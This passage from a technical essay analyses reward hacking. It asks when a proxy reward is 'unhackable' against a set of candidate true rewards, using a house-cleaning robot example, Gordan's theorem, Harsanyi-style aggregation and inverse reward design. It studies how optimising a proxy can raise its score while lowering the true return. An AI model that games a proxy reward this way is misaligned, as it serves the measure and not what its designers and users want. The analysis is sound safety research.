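The same proxies work for a much larger set of candidates. Originally, the owner knew only that the kitchen was worth at least 1.5. Across all those values, the only contested comparison is still the attic and bedroom together against the kitchen, so [1, 1, 2] is unhackable against all of these infinitely many candidates. If the kitchen might be worth as little as 1.2, the comparison between the kitchen and the bedroom is also contested. The proxy must then value those two rooms equally and the attic at zero, as [0, 1, 1] does. If the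 kitchen might be worth as little as 0.75, the comparison between the kitchen and the attic is contested too, and only [0, 0, 0] is unhackable against every candidate.

The second owner, whose candidates are [1, 1.5, 3] and [3, 1.5, 1], is already in that position. Her candidates disagree about whether the attic is worth more than the kitchen and whether it is worth more than the bedroom, so the proxy must give all three rooms the same value. They also disagree about whether the attic and bedroom together are worth more than the kitchen, so twice that value must equal the value itself, which means it must be zero.

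Small errors are less of a problem on a finite policy set than on a broad one, because a finite set has a smallest non-zero gap between proxy returns, and sufficiently small errors cannot reverse it. The proxy [1, 1, 2] is unhackable against every reward that differs from it by at most 0.5 in each room. For [1, 1.5, 2] the limit is only about 0.17, because the attic and bedroom together return just 0.5 more than the kitchen, and errors in all three rooms can combine to reverse that gap.

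*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* says that such exceptions exist essentially because one can change a reward slightly without changing how it ranks a finite list of policies, and that they are unlikely to help much in practice. This seems too pessimistic about [1, 1, 2], which covers an unbounded range of kitchen values. But the guarantee vanishes once the robot can randomise. Suppose it switches from cleaning only the bedroom to always cleaning the attic and also cleaning the kitchen one time in ten. The proxy return rises from 1 to 1.2, while the true return falls from 1.5 to 1.2 under one candidate and to 1.3 under the other.

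### Does the definition demand too much?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" even for a single true reward. They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the designer's goal. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. But on a broad policy set with two non-equivalent candidate rewards, average speed fails the universal definition, and so does its negative, which would reward gridlock. The definition therefore cannot help a designer choose between them.

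A failed test is also weak evidence that training will go wrong. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* optimised proxies at various distances from a true reward in four kinds of small environment. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. By Theorem 1, every proxy in the experiment was hackable unless it was equivalent to the true reward or one of the two was constant, so hackability was far more common than this decline. The 19.3% rate may not carry over to real systems, because the experiment used randomly generated rewards.

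Some reversals do no harm in the ordinary sense. Marklund and colleagues propose judging an agent against the baseline value, the return if nobody deploys the agent. If nobody else cleans the first owner's house, the baseline is 0. Both options in her contested comparison are worth between 2 and 3, so either leaves her better off than having no robot.

Other reversals are too small to matter. The visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε everywhere, a policy's two returns therefore differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and a policy change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, while rewards between 0 and 1 allow returns of up to 10. The universal definition does not distinguish such a loss from a disastrous one. The bound is useful only when ε is small,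 but Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

The main argument for the definition is still that a guarantee must hold whichever reward is true. Liu and colleagues accept this requirement and prove a lower bound on the improvement in true return that holds for every reward in their set. They avoid the impossibility by comparing the trained policy only with a reference policy, rather than comparing every pair of policies.

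This suggests that the requirement is too strong because it covers too many policies. If the first owner's robot keeps to eight policies, her proxy only has to tie one pair to cover every candidate. Once every pair of randomised policies counts, the contested comparisons span the whole space, and the proxy has to tie all the policies.

If the robot has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not for all three, [1, 1, 2] scores the two options equally. Even this single tie matters, because the robot may make the worse choice and lose the owner 0.5 in reward. But a proxy that favoured one option would be wrong under one of her two candidates, and she does not know which candidate is true.

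## Is it enough to be unhackable against at least one admissible reward?

On a broad policy set, the existential definition only checks whether the proxy is already among the candidates. By Theorem 1, a proxy P is unhackable against an admissible reward R only if P is constant, R is constant, or the two are equivalent. P therefore passes the existential test exactly when at least one of these is true:

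- P is constant;
- the admissible set T contains a constant reward;
- T contains a reward equivalent to P.

Like the result for the universal definition, this is a short deduction from Theorem 1, not a published theorem.

Every reward in T passes this test when used as a proxy, so the test is trivial whenever the designer builds T around the proxy P. If T contains every reward within some distance or angle of P, then it contains P itself, and P passes however large that distance or angle is.

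A failure also means little. Suppose the cleaning robot can randomise and the first owner's candidates are [1, 1.5, 2] and [1, 1.5, 3]. The proxy [1, 1.5, 2.5] is wrong about the kitchen by only 0.5, whichever candidate is true, but it fails because it is equivalent to neither. If the kitchen's true value is 2, one reversal is to stop cleaning the attic and instead clean the kitchen with probability 0.45 and otherwise clean nothing. This raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.125 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.9. When T is a finite list, almost every proxy fails in this way.

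Every proxy passes this test if T contains a constant reward, which is easy to include by accident. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any statement that one course of events is at least as good as another, and with any demonstration of optimal behaviour. If T contains every reward consistent with such feedback, it contains the zero reward. For the test to exclude any proxy, the designer has to remove constant rewards from T or collect feedback that some behaviour is strictly better than another.

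### Ruling out only unanimous reversals

The weaker requirement forbids only policy changes that raise the proxy return but lower the return under every admissible reward. On a broad policy set, the proxies that meet it can be described simply.

Call a weighted average of finitely many admissible rewards a mixture if its weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose that the policy set is broad and that T is compact, which means closed and bounded, as every finite set is. Then P has no unanimous reversal if and only if at least one of these is true:

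- P ranks policies as some non-negative weighted sum of admissible rewards does;
- some mixture of admissible rewards is constant.

One direction is easy to prove. If P ranks policies the same way as a weighted sum of the candidate rewards, any step that raises P also raises the sum, so it must raise at least one of the rewards in it. If a mixture is constant, the gains from any step average to zero under its weights, so no step can lower the return under every candidate, and every proxy passes.

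The other direction uses Gordan's theorem of the alternative, a result about systems of linear inequalities. We can represent each reward by a vector whose inner product with a small change in visit counts is the resulting change in return. Constant rewards have the zero vector. Let p be the proxy's vector and r the vector of an admissible reward. Since the policy set is broad, it contains a policy from which every sufficiently small change in visit counts is possible. A unanimous reversal therefore exists exactly when some direction v satisfies p·v > 0 and r·v < 0 for every r.

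Now collect p and all the vectors −r in one set K. A unanimous reversal is a direction v that has a positive inner product with every member of K. Gordan's theorem says that either such a v exists or some mixture of members of K is the zero vector, and never both. To see why, let v be the mixture of members of K that lies closest to zero. (There is a closest one because K is compact.)

Suppose v is not zero, and let k be any member of K. Every point on the segment from v to k is also a mixture, so none is closer to zero than v. This requires k·v to be at least v·v, which is positive. Thus v has a positive inner product with every member of K, and a small step along v is a unanimous reversal.

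If v is zero, there are non-negative weights α and β₁, …, βₙ, adding up to 1, with

αp = β₁r₁ + … + βₙrₙ.

If α is positive, dividing by it shows that p is a non-negative weighted sum of admissible rewards. If α is zero, the right-hand side is a mixture equal to zero, and therefore constant. This completes the proof, which also shows how to find a unanimous reversal by computing the point closest to zero.

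When T has a single member, the result reduces to Theorem 1. For larger sets, it is the existential test with T replaced by its convex hull, the set of all mixtures of rewards in T. A non-negative weighted sum of these rewards whose weights are not all zero is a positive multiple of a mixture, so it ranks policies as that mixture does. P therefore has no unanimous reversal exactly when P is constant, the hull contains a constant reward, or the hull contains a reward equivalent to P.

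The hull appears because a step that loses under every reward in T also loses under every mixture of them, as it does under the mean reward. T and its hull therefore have the same unanimous reversals. If T is convex, the two definitions agree, and the order of the quantifiers does not matter.

### The robot with randomised policies

A randomised robot cleans each room with some probability, and its return is the sum of each room's value times the probability of cleaning it. The three probabilities can vary independently, so the policy set is broad, and the only constant reward is [0, 0, 0].

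Suppose a third owner's candidates are [2, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 2], and the proxy is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy isn't equivalent to either candidate, so it fails the existential test. It is also the average of the two, so it has no unanimous reversal. The table shows one reversal for each candidate.

| Change of policy | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | [2, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the attic to the bedroom and kitchen | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
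| From the kitchen to the attic and bedroom | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 1 |

In each row, one true return falls by 1 and the other rises by 3, so their average rises by 1, as does the proxy return.

Few other proxies pass this test for this owner. Under both of her candidates, and every weighted sum of them, the bedroom is worth exactly the average of the attic and the kitchen. The proxy [1, 0.9, 1] puts the bedroom slightly below that average. If the robot stops cleaning the bedroom and cleans the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.48 each, the proxy return rises from 0.9 to 0.96, while the true return falls from 1 to 0.96 under both candidates.

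For the first owner, whose candidates are [1, 1.5, 2] and [1, 1.5, 3], the proxy [1, 1, 1] has a larger unanimous reversal. Suppose the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen with probability 0.6 to cleaning only the attic with probability 1. The proxy return rises from 0.6 to 1, but the true return falls from 1.2 to 1 if the kitchen is worth 2, and from 1.8 to 1 if it is worth 3.

The proxies that pass for her are [0, 0, 0] and the positive multiples of [1, 1.5, k] with k between 2 and 3. These include [1, 1.5, 2.5], which failed the existential test. The proxy [1, 1, 2] fails, although it is unhackable against both candidates when the robot is deterministic. It fails because it gives the bedroom and the attic equal reward, while both candidates give the bedroom 1.5 times the attic's reward. The earlier reversal for [1, 1, 2], from the bedroom to the attic with an occasional kitchen,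 was unanimous.

On a finite policy set, only one direction of the theorem is guaranteed. A proxy that is unhackable against some mixture has no unanimous reversal, but a proxy with no unanimous reversal can still be hackable against every mixture. Suppose an owner has two floor polishes and has forgotten which one damages her floor. Using the right polish is worth 1, using the wrong one is worth −3, and leaving the floor alone is worth 0. The proxy reward is 1 for using either polish and 0 for leaving the floor alone. If her robot must choose deterministically, there is no unanimous reversal, because each polish may be the right one. But if w is the probability that the first polish is right, the two polishes have average values of 4w − 3 and 1 − 4w. These add up to −2, so at least one is negative. The proxy ranks that polish above leaving the floor alone, so it is hackable against every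 mixture. If the robot can toss a coin to choose a polish, there is a unanimous reversal, because switching from leaving the floor alone to tossing the coin raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the expected true return from 0 to −1, whichever polish is right.

### The same theorem in economics

Economists have known a close relative of this theorem since Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi considered a group of people and a social planner who all rank lotteries by expected utility. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. According to Mongin (1994), Harsanyi repeatedly used this result to justify utilitarianism.

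The theorem applies to proxies if we treat the admissible rewards as the individuals and the proxy as the planner. Visit counts replace the lottery's probabilities, since returns are linear in visit counts just as expected utility is linear in probabilities.

Harsanyi's condition allows negative weights. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, work out which stronger conditions rule them out. The version closest to hackability concerns functions f₀, f₁, …, fₙ whose possible combinations of values form a convex set. If f₀ rises whenever all the others rise, then

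κf₀ = λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ + μ,

where κ and the λs are non-negative and the λs are not all zero. If f₀ is the proxy return and the other functions are the true returns under the candidates, this is almost the theorem above for a finite T. The case κ = 0 is the one in which a mixture is constant.

The remaining difference is that De Meyer and Mongin require f₀ to rise when all the others do, whereas a proxy without unanimous reversals may also stay the same. On a broad policy set with a compact T, the only such proxies that do stay the same are constant. If a non-constant proxy stayed the same on a step that lowered every candidate, tilting the step slightly in the direction p would raise the proxy and still lower every candidate, which is a unanimous reversal.

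De Meyer and Mongin also show why the exception for constant mixtures is unavoidable. In their example, the options are points (x, y) and the functions are f₀ = x, f₁ = y and f₂ = −y. An owner who did not know whether cleaning the bedroom was good or bad would be in this position, with candidates [0, 1, 0] and [0, −1, 0]. No step lowers the return under both candidates, so every proxy passes, including one that rewards only cleaning the attic. De Meyer and Mongin exclude such cases by assuming that at least one change improves all of f₁, …, fₙ. If the policy set is broad and T is compact, this is equivalent to assuming that no mixture is constant, by Gordan's theorem. The first and third owners meet the condition because a clean house is better than a dirty one under each of their candidates.

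*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to people who each have a set of utility functions. One reason given for the extension is that other people's preferences may be only partially identified, which is also the designer's problem. When there is one person, whose set is convex, and the planner can rank every pair of lotteries, the planner's utility function must belong to that person's set, up to a non-negative factor and an added constant. This is again a membership test on a convex set. The result would also apply to a household in which several owners are each unsure of their own values. A proxy that respects their unanimous judgements is then a weighted sum of one candidate from each owner.

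They have to assume that a certain set is closed, and they give an example where, without that assumption, the planner's utility is only a limit of weighted sums. Compactness plays the same role for hackability. The first owner originally knew only that the kitchen was worth at least 1.5, with no upper limit. The proxy [0, 0, 1], which rewards only the kitchen, has no unanimous reversal with that set, because any change that raises the proxy return also raises the true return if the kitchen is valuable enough. But every mixture of her candidates gives the attic a value of 1, so none is equivalent to the proxy, which is only a limit of rewards such as [0.01, 0.015, 1]. If she decides that the kitchen is worth at most 100, a unanimous reversal appears. The robot can stop cleaning the attic and instead clean the kitchen one time in 200, which raises the proxy return by 0.005 and lowers the true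 return from 1 to at most 0.5.

A second line of work starts from rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that if such a ranking satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility, it corresponds to a set of utility functions. One lottery ranks at least as high as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) gives the counterpart for uncertain probabilities, the unanimity rule described earlier. The set of utility functions is unique only in a limited sense, because adding mixtures of its members leaves the ranking unchanged. For the same reason, a test that uses only unanimous comparisons cannot distinguish T from its hull.

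Harsanyi's mathematics applies here better than his moral interpretation does. His individuals all exist, so when a policy helps some and harms others, every gain and loss is real. Here only one admissible reward is true, and gains under the others don't compensate the designer for a loss under it. The weights also mean little without a common scale. Multiplying [2, 1, 0] by ten leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but the weights that produce [1, 1, 1] change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.05 and 0.5. Such rescaling doesn't affect which proxies pass, but it does affect an average under a prior.

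The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that aggregation becomes impossible in general when individuals have different beliefs. For hackability, this corresponds to a designer who is unsure both how the environment works and what the true reward is. If each candidate reward comes with its own transition probabilities, the same policy has different visit counts under each, and the proof above no longer applies.

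### The worst-case return

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, study a decision maker who has a set of probability distributions and must rank every pair of options. The ranking must agree with every judgement that all the distributions share. If the ranking also satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, it is the same as one based on a single distribution from the set. This parallels choosing a single mixture as the proxy.

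Their main theorem concerns a different complete ranking, which judges each option by its worst expected utility. The corresponding objective for the robot is the worst-case return,

W(π) = min J_R(π) over all R in T.

The minimum return across the admissible rewards has no unanimous reversals on any policy set, because a change of policy that lowers the return under every admissible reward cannot raise the minimum.

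The worst-case return still differs from every proxy considered so far, because it is generally not the return of any reward function. For the third owner, cleaning only the attic has returns of 2 and 0 under her two candidates, and cleaning only the kitchen has returns of 0 and 2, so each has a worst-case return of 0. Cleaning only the attic or only the kitchen, each with probability 0.5, has a return of 1 under both candidates, so its worst-case return is 1. No reward function could rank this mixture above both of the other policies, because its return would have to lie between theirs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers the same objective, called MaxMin, for an agent that chooses between one unit of a first reward and one unit of a second.

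W satisfies the test without being a mixture, so the weighted-sum theorem applies only to proxies that are reward functions. W can still rise while the true return falls. If the true reward is [2, 1, 0], switching the robot from the attic to the blend raises W from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

Gilboa and colleagues also describe how extreme the worst-case rule can be. Suppose an option is worth 1 in every state but one, where it is worth slightly less than zero. If the decision maker knows nothing about the probabilities, the rule ranks this option below a guaranteed payoff of zero. A designer who applies the rule to a hundred candidate rewards could likewise give up a gain under ninety-nine of them to avoid a tiny loss under the last.

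### Is avoiding unanimous harm enough?

In a summary for general readers, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon call the unanimity principle behind Harsanyi's theorem "quite weak". Weakness helps in an argument for utilitarianism, because more people will accept a weak premise, but it is a drawback in a safety test. A proxy can pass even if a change that raises it causes a large loss under all the plausible candidate rewards, as long as the change does no harm under one implausible candidate.

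Adding such a candidate can make a failing proxy pass. The proxy [1, 0, 0] fails for the first owner. If she adds [1, 0, 0] to her candidates as a remote possibility, the proxy passes, although a switch from the kitchen to the attic still loses 1 or 2 under her original candidates. Adding a reward and its opposite would make every proxy pass. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a complementary principle for groups, under which the social ranking has to respect every combination of utility functions drawn from the individuals' sets. A single proxy cannot do this when the candidates conflict, because it can represent only one mixture of them.

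Failing the test, however, is a serious fault. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Preferring the policy that the proxy ranks higher in a unanimous reversal fails even this standard, because the designer already knows enough to reject it.

Suppose no mixture of admissible rewards is constant, and training finds a policy that maximises a non-constant proxy. If the proxy passes, no other policy has a higher return under every candidate, because such a policy would also have a higher return under the corresponding mixture and therefore under the proxy. Without this guarantee, the result can be bad. If the first owner's robot has time for only one room and maximises the proxy [1.2, 1, 1], it goes to the attic, which is worth 1, when the kitchen is worth 2 or 3.

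The test is also harder to pass than its definition suggests. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, visit counts vary along 300 dimensions. If the designer has 20 linearly independent candidates, their weighted sums span only 20 of these, and no mixture is constant, so almost every reward function has a unanimous reversal with them. A proxy that isn't derived from the candidates will therefore probably fail. A passing proxy can still pass after small errors in every direction only if the candidates span all 300 dimensions.

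Bewley's rule for decisions offers much stronger protection. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011), the decision maker leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution. A robot following the corresponding rule changes its policy only if the change raises the true return under every candidate. But this can prevent any change at all. Suppose the third owner's robot always cleans exactly one room, which it may choose at random. Its returns under [2, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 2] then always add up to 2, so any change that raises one lowers the other, and the robot keeps whatever policy it starts with. Every proxy passes the test for unanimous reversals in this case, including one that always sends the robot to the attic, where cleaning is worth nothing if [0, 1, 2] is true.

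## What changes when hackability is averaged over a prior?

For a designer with a prior over the candidate rewards, a proxy's average hackability depends on whether she averages the returns, the yes-or-no results for whether the proxy is hackable against each candidate, the losses of true return, or the share of policy pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The table gives each average for the first owner's proxy [1, 1, 1], when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] with probability 0.75 and [1, 1.5, 3] with probability 0.25.

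| Quantity averaged | Deterministic robot | Randomised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Passes | Fails |
| Verdicts | Hackable with probability 0.25 | Hackable with probability 1 |
| Losses, for the one step that is worst on average | 0 | Just under 1.25 |
| Losses, for the worst step under each candidate | 0.125 | Just under 1.25 |
| Share of policy pairs in the wrong order | 0.9% | 9.8%, for random directions |

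The figures in the table, and the general statements about hackability behind them, are short deductions, not published theorems.

### Averaging the returns

Averaging the returns leaves a single true reward, the mean reward, so Theorem 1 applies. On a broad policy set, a non-constant proxy passes the mean-reward test only if it is equivalent to the mean reward or the mean reward is constant. The first owner's mean reward is [1, 1.5, 2.25]. If her robot can randomise, only this reward, its positive multiples and [0, 0, 0] pass, so [1, 1, 1] fails.

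The mean reward is a sensible target because a policy that maximises it has the highest expected true return given only the prior. But as a test of other proxies on a broad policy set, it has no tolerance for error. If the owner revises the probability of [1, 1.5, 3] from 0.25 to 0.26, the mean moves to [1, 1.5, 2.26], and the proxy that matched the old mean fails the test.

The test breaks down in the opposite way when the mean is constant, as it is under any symmetric prior (one that treats each reward R and its opposite −R as equally likely). Suppose a designer knows so little that she draws each room's value independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. No change of policy alters the average return, so every proxy passes, even one that rewards leaving the whole house dirty. A pass here shows only that, on average, no proxy is better or worse than any other.

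### Averaging the verdicts

By Theorem 1, the probability that a non-constant proxy is hackable on a broad policy set is 1 minus the prior probability that the true reward is constant or equivalent to the proxy. A prior that spreads its probability smoothly over room values gives these rewards zero probability, because the rewards equivalent to a proxy form a single ray in a space of several dimensions. Every non-constant proxy is then hackable with probability 1. The exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where the space has one dimension and the ray is half of it. Under the symmetric prior above, every proxy passes the mean-reward test, even though every non-constant proxy is hackable with probability 1.

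If the prior has only a few candidates, the non-constant proxy least likely to be hackable is the most probable candidate, after adding up the probabilities of equivalent candidates. For the first owner's randomised robot, the probability of being hackable is 0.25 for [1, 1.5, 2] and 1 for the mean reward, [1, 1.5, 2.25].

The choice between the most probable reward and the mean is familiar in reward learning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions into a probability distribution over rewards. Javed, Brown and colleagues note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) that such methods often then optimise either the mean reward or the single most probable one. Averaging verdicts favours the most probable reward, but for a poor reason, since a verdict ignores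 how much two rewards differ. The proxy [1, 1.5, 2.01] is almost identical to [1, 1.5, 2], yet it is hackable with probability 1, just as a proxy that rewards dirt would be.

The probability of hackability is more informative on a finite policy set. For the deterministic robot, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is hackable when the kitchen's value exceeds 2.5. If that value is uniformly distributed between 1.5 and 3.5, the probability of hackability is 0.5.

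### Averaging the losses

Losses distinguish a near miss from a disaster, but the designer has to decide whether to average before or after looking for the worst step. With U as the set of steps up and G_R(u) as the gain of step u under reward R, the two options are

largest average loss = max over u in U of E[−G_R(u)],

average largest loss = E[max over u in U of −G_R(u)],

where a negative maximum counts as zero.

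Let p be the probability of [1, 1.5, 3]. For the deterministic robot, only the step up from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom can cause a loss. It loses 0.5 under [1, 1.5, 3] and gains 0.5 under [1, 1.5, 2], so its average loss is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5, and the largest average loss is max(0, p − 0.5). If we instead find the largest loss under each candidate and then average, we get 0.5p, because the largest loss is 0.5 under [1, 1.5, 3] and 0 under [1, 1.5, 2]. The two measures agree only when p is 0 or 1. At p = 0.5, the largest average loss is 0 and the average of the largest losses is 0.25.

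The average largest loss is never smaller than the largest average loss, because it allows a different step for each candidate. The second owner's case shows this more clearly. Suppose her candidates, [1, 1.5, 3] and [3, 1.5, 1], are equally likely. Each has a reversal that loses 0.5, so the average largest loss is 0.5. But a step that loses 0.5 under one candidate gains 3.5 under the other, and the largest average loss is 0.

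Ordinary training uses only the proxy, not the true reward, so it can't take a different step for each candidate. The largest average loss is therefore the better guide to what a designer should expect to lose, although it lets gains under one candidate cancel losses under another. The average largest loss suits a designer who wants a figure that holds for every search method, including one that happens to take the most harmful step under whichever candidate is true.

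Both measures rise sharply when the robot can randomise. The worst step is then from cleaning only the kitchen with probability just under 1 to always cleaning only the attic. It raises the proxy [1, 1, 1] slightly but lowers the true reward by almost 1 or almost 2, depending on the candidate. At p = 0.25 both measures are just under 1.25, because the same step is worst under both candidates.

The largest average loss shrinks as the proxy approaches the mean, unlike the average verdict. The proxy [1, 1.5, 2.5] is hackable with probability 1 against the first owner's candidates, but its largest average loss is just under 0.25. A proxy far from the true reward must allow a substantial loss. *STARC* (2023), which develops distance measures for rewards, proves that for any two rewards there are two policies whose returns are equal under one reward and differ under the other by at least a fixed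 multiple of the distance between the rewards. This difference is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns.

### Averaging over pairs of policies

Skalse and colleagues suggest counting the misordered policies, which requires a distribution over policies. The simplest assumption is that the difference between two policies' visit counts is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of pairs in the wrong order is then the angle between the two rewards divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees gives 10%.

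The formula is standard geometry. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto prove it when presenting Goemans and Williamson's algorithm for dividing a network into two parts. Only the component of the difference in the plane of the two reward vectors affects either return, and all directions in that plane are equally likely. The two returns change in opposite directions only when this component lies in one of two wedges on opposite sides of the origin. Each wedge is as wide as the angle θ between the rewards, so together they cover 2θ of the 360 degrees.

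We have to measure the angle after removing any part of the rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the projected angle. Nothing needs removing for the cleaning robot. The angle between [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1.5, 2] is 15.2 degrees, so the proxy gets 8.5% of policy pairs wrong. The angle between [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1.5, 3] is 24.9 degrees, which gives 13.8%. The average over the prior is 9.8%. Under the symmetric prior the average angle is 90 degrees, so any non-constant proxy gets half of all pairs wrong on average.

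These percentages depend heavily on the assumption about directions. If we count pairs of deterministic policies instead, the proxy misorders 1 of the 28 pairs (3.6%) under [1, 1.5, 3] and none under [1, 1.5, 2].

The direction of training isn't random either. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* models training as steepest ascent, in which visit counts move in whatever direction raises the proxy return fastest. At first this is the proxy's own direction, and the true return rises too if the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches the boundary of the possible visit counts, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the true return may then fall.

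A robot with time for at most one room shows both stages. Its proxy reward is [1.2, 1, 1], its true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], and it starts by cleaning nothing. Steepest ascent raises all three cleaning probabilities until they add up to 1, at 0.375 for the attic and 0.3125 for each of the others, which raises the true return from 0 to 1.78. After that, the proxy can only rise if probability moves to the attic, and the true return falls to 1 by the time the robot cleans only the attic. The angle between the rewards is 28.6 degrees, so the formula gives a share of 16%, but on this path the reversals are exactly the steps taken after it reaches the boundary.

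Learned rewards have a related problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, and optimisation can still concentrate on responses that the model greatly overrates. A low average share of misordered pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model will correctly order the pairs that arise in training.

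### Scale and weights

The mean reward depends on the scale of each candidate, even when that scale doesn't affect how the candidate ranks policies. The third owner's candidates are [2, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 2]. With equal weights, their mean is [1, 1, 1], so the proxy [1, 1, 1] passes the mean-reward test on randomised policies. Doubling the second candidate to [0, 2, 4] leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but the mean becomes [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy fails the test.

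Changing the weights has the same effect. If the original candidates have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the mean is [2/3, 1, 4/3], which ranks policies the same way as [1, 1.5, 2]. In general, doubling a candidate's rewards changes the ranking in the same way as doubling its odds. A prior over rankings therefore does not determine the mean. The designer also needs to know how large the reward differences are under each candidate relative to the others, which cannot be learned from rankings alone.

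One remedy is to rescale each candidate so that its worst return is 0 and its best is 1. For the third owner, this restores the tie between the rooms, whether or not someone has doubled the second candidate. But it assumes that every candidate has equal stakes, and it makes the mean depend on what the robot can do. If the kitchen door is locked, returns from the other two rooms range from 0 to 3 under [2, 1, 0] and from 0 to 1 under [0, 1, 2]. After rescaling, the bedroom is worth twice as much as the attic under the mean, although they were worth the same with the door open.

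The probability of hackability and the share of misordered pairs depend on the prior's weights but not on the scale of the rewards, since rescaling a reward changes neither its ranking nor its direction. The average losses depend on both weights and scale.

### Inverse reward design

All these averages need a prior from somewhere. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, infers one from the proxy that the designer wrote. Its model is

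Pr(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where π is the behaviour that the proxy produces in the environment the designer had in mind, J(π) is its true return there, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over true rewards into a posterior.

Suppose a robot has time for either the attic or the bedroom. Its owner considers two proxies, one for each room, and chooses the bedroom proxy. The two candidates for the true values of the attic and bedroom are [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 1], equally likely beforehand, and β is 2. The bedroom proxy leads to a true return of 1.5 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, so the odds in favour of the first are e to 1, a probability of 73%. Doubling the values in both candidates raises this probability to 88%, although each candidate still ranks the rooms the same way. The model treats the size of rewards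 as evidence about how careful the designer was, so a value of β is meaningful only for a given reward scale.

In realistic problems the probabilities are hard to compute, because the model has to compare the written proxy with every other proxy the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. *Inverse Reward Design* uses two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative proxies, and the other treats the proxy as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

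The paper tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a map with dirt, grass and a target, and the robot then faces maps where 5% of the cells are lava. Since the training map had no lava, every value for lava explains the written reward equally well, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean value of lava is zero. A robot that plans with the mean reward will then cross lava whenever that shortens its path, while a risk-averse robot will avoid it.

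The experiments used risk-averse planning. In the simpler versions, this largely kept the robot off the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but one of them registered lava as the target. The risk-averse robot went to the target that both sensors detected. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

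This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as the paper notes. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines this caution with questions to a human, who picks the reward that produces the best behaviour in each new environment. The answers narrow the posterior, so the robot has less to be cautious about.

Unlike planning with the mean, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the third owner's robot must choose one room for certain, it chooses the bedroom, because the worst-case values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 0, 1 and 0. If every return is instead measured relative to cleaning the attic, the candidates become [0, −1, −2] and [0, 1, 2], and the worst-case values become 0, −1 and −2. The robot then chooses the attic, even though neither candidate's ranking of the rooms has changed.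 *Inverse Reward Design* tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing with the behaviour that the written reward produced in training, though it suggests that the right choice varies with the situation.

### Between the mean and the worst case

A simple compromise is to subtract a penalty for variance from the mean, which is one of the planning rules in Liampas. Applied to returns, this rule can fail even the weakest of the five tests. Suppose the penalty is twice the variance. For the first owner, cleaning only the kitchen has a mean return of 2.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so it scores 1.875. Always cleaning the attic, and also the bedroom with probability 0.6, returns 1.9 under both candidates, so it scores 1.9. Switching from the kitchen to the other two rooms raises the score but lowers the true return under both candidates, from 2 or 3 to 1.9, which is a unanimous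 reversal. This happens because the rule penalises the kitchen for the chance that it returns 3 instead of 2.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show where the variance penalty comes from. They start from the formula

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

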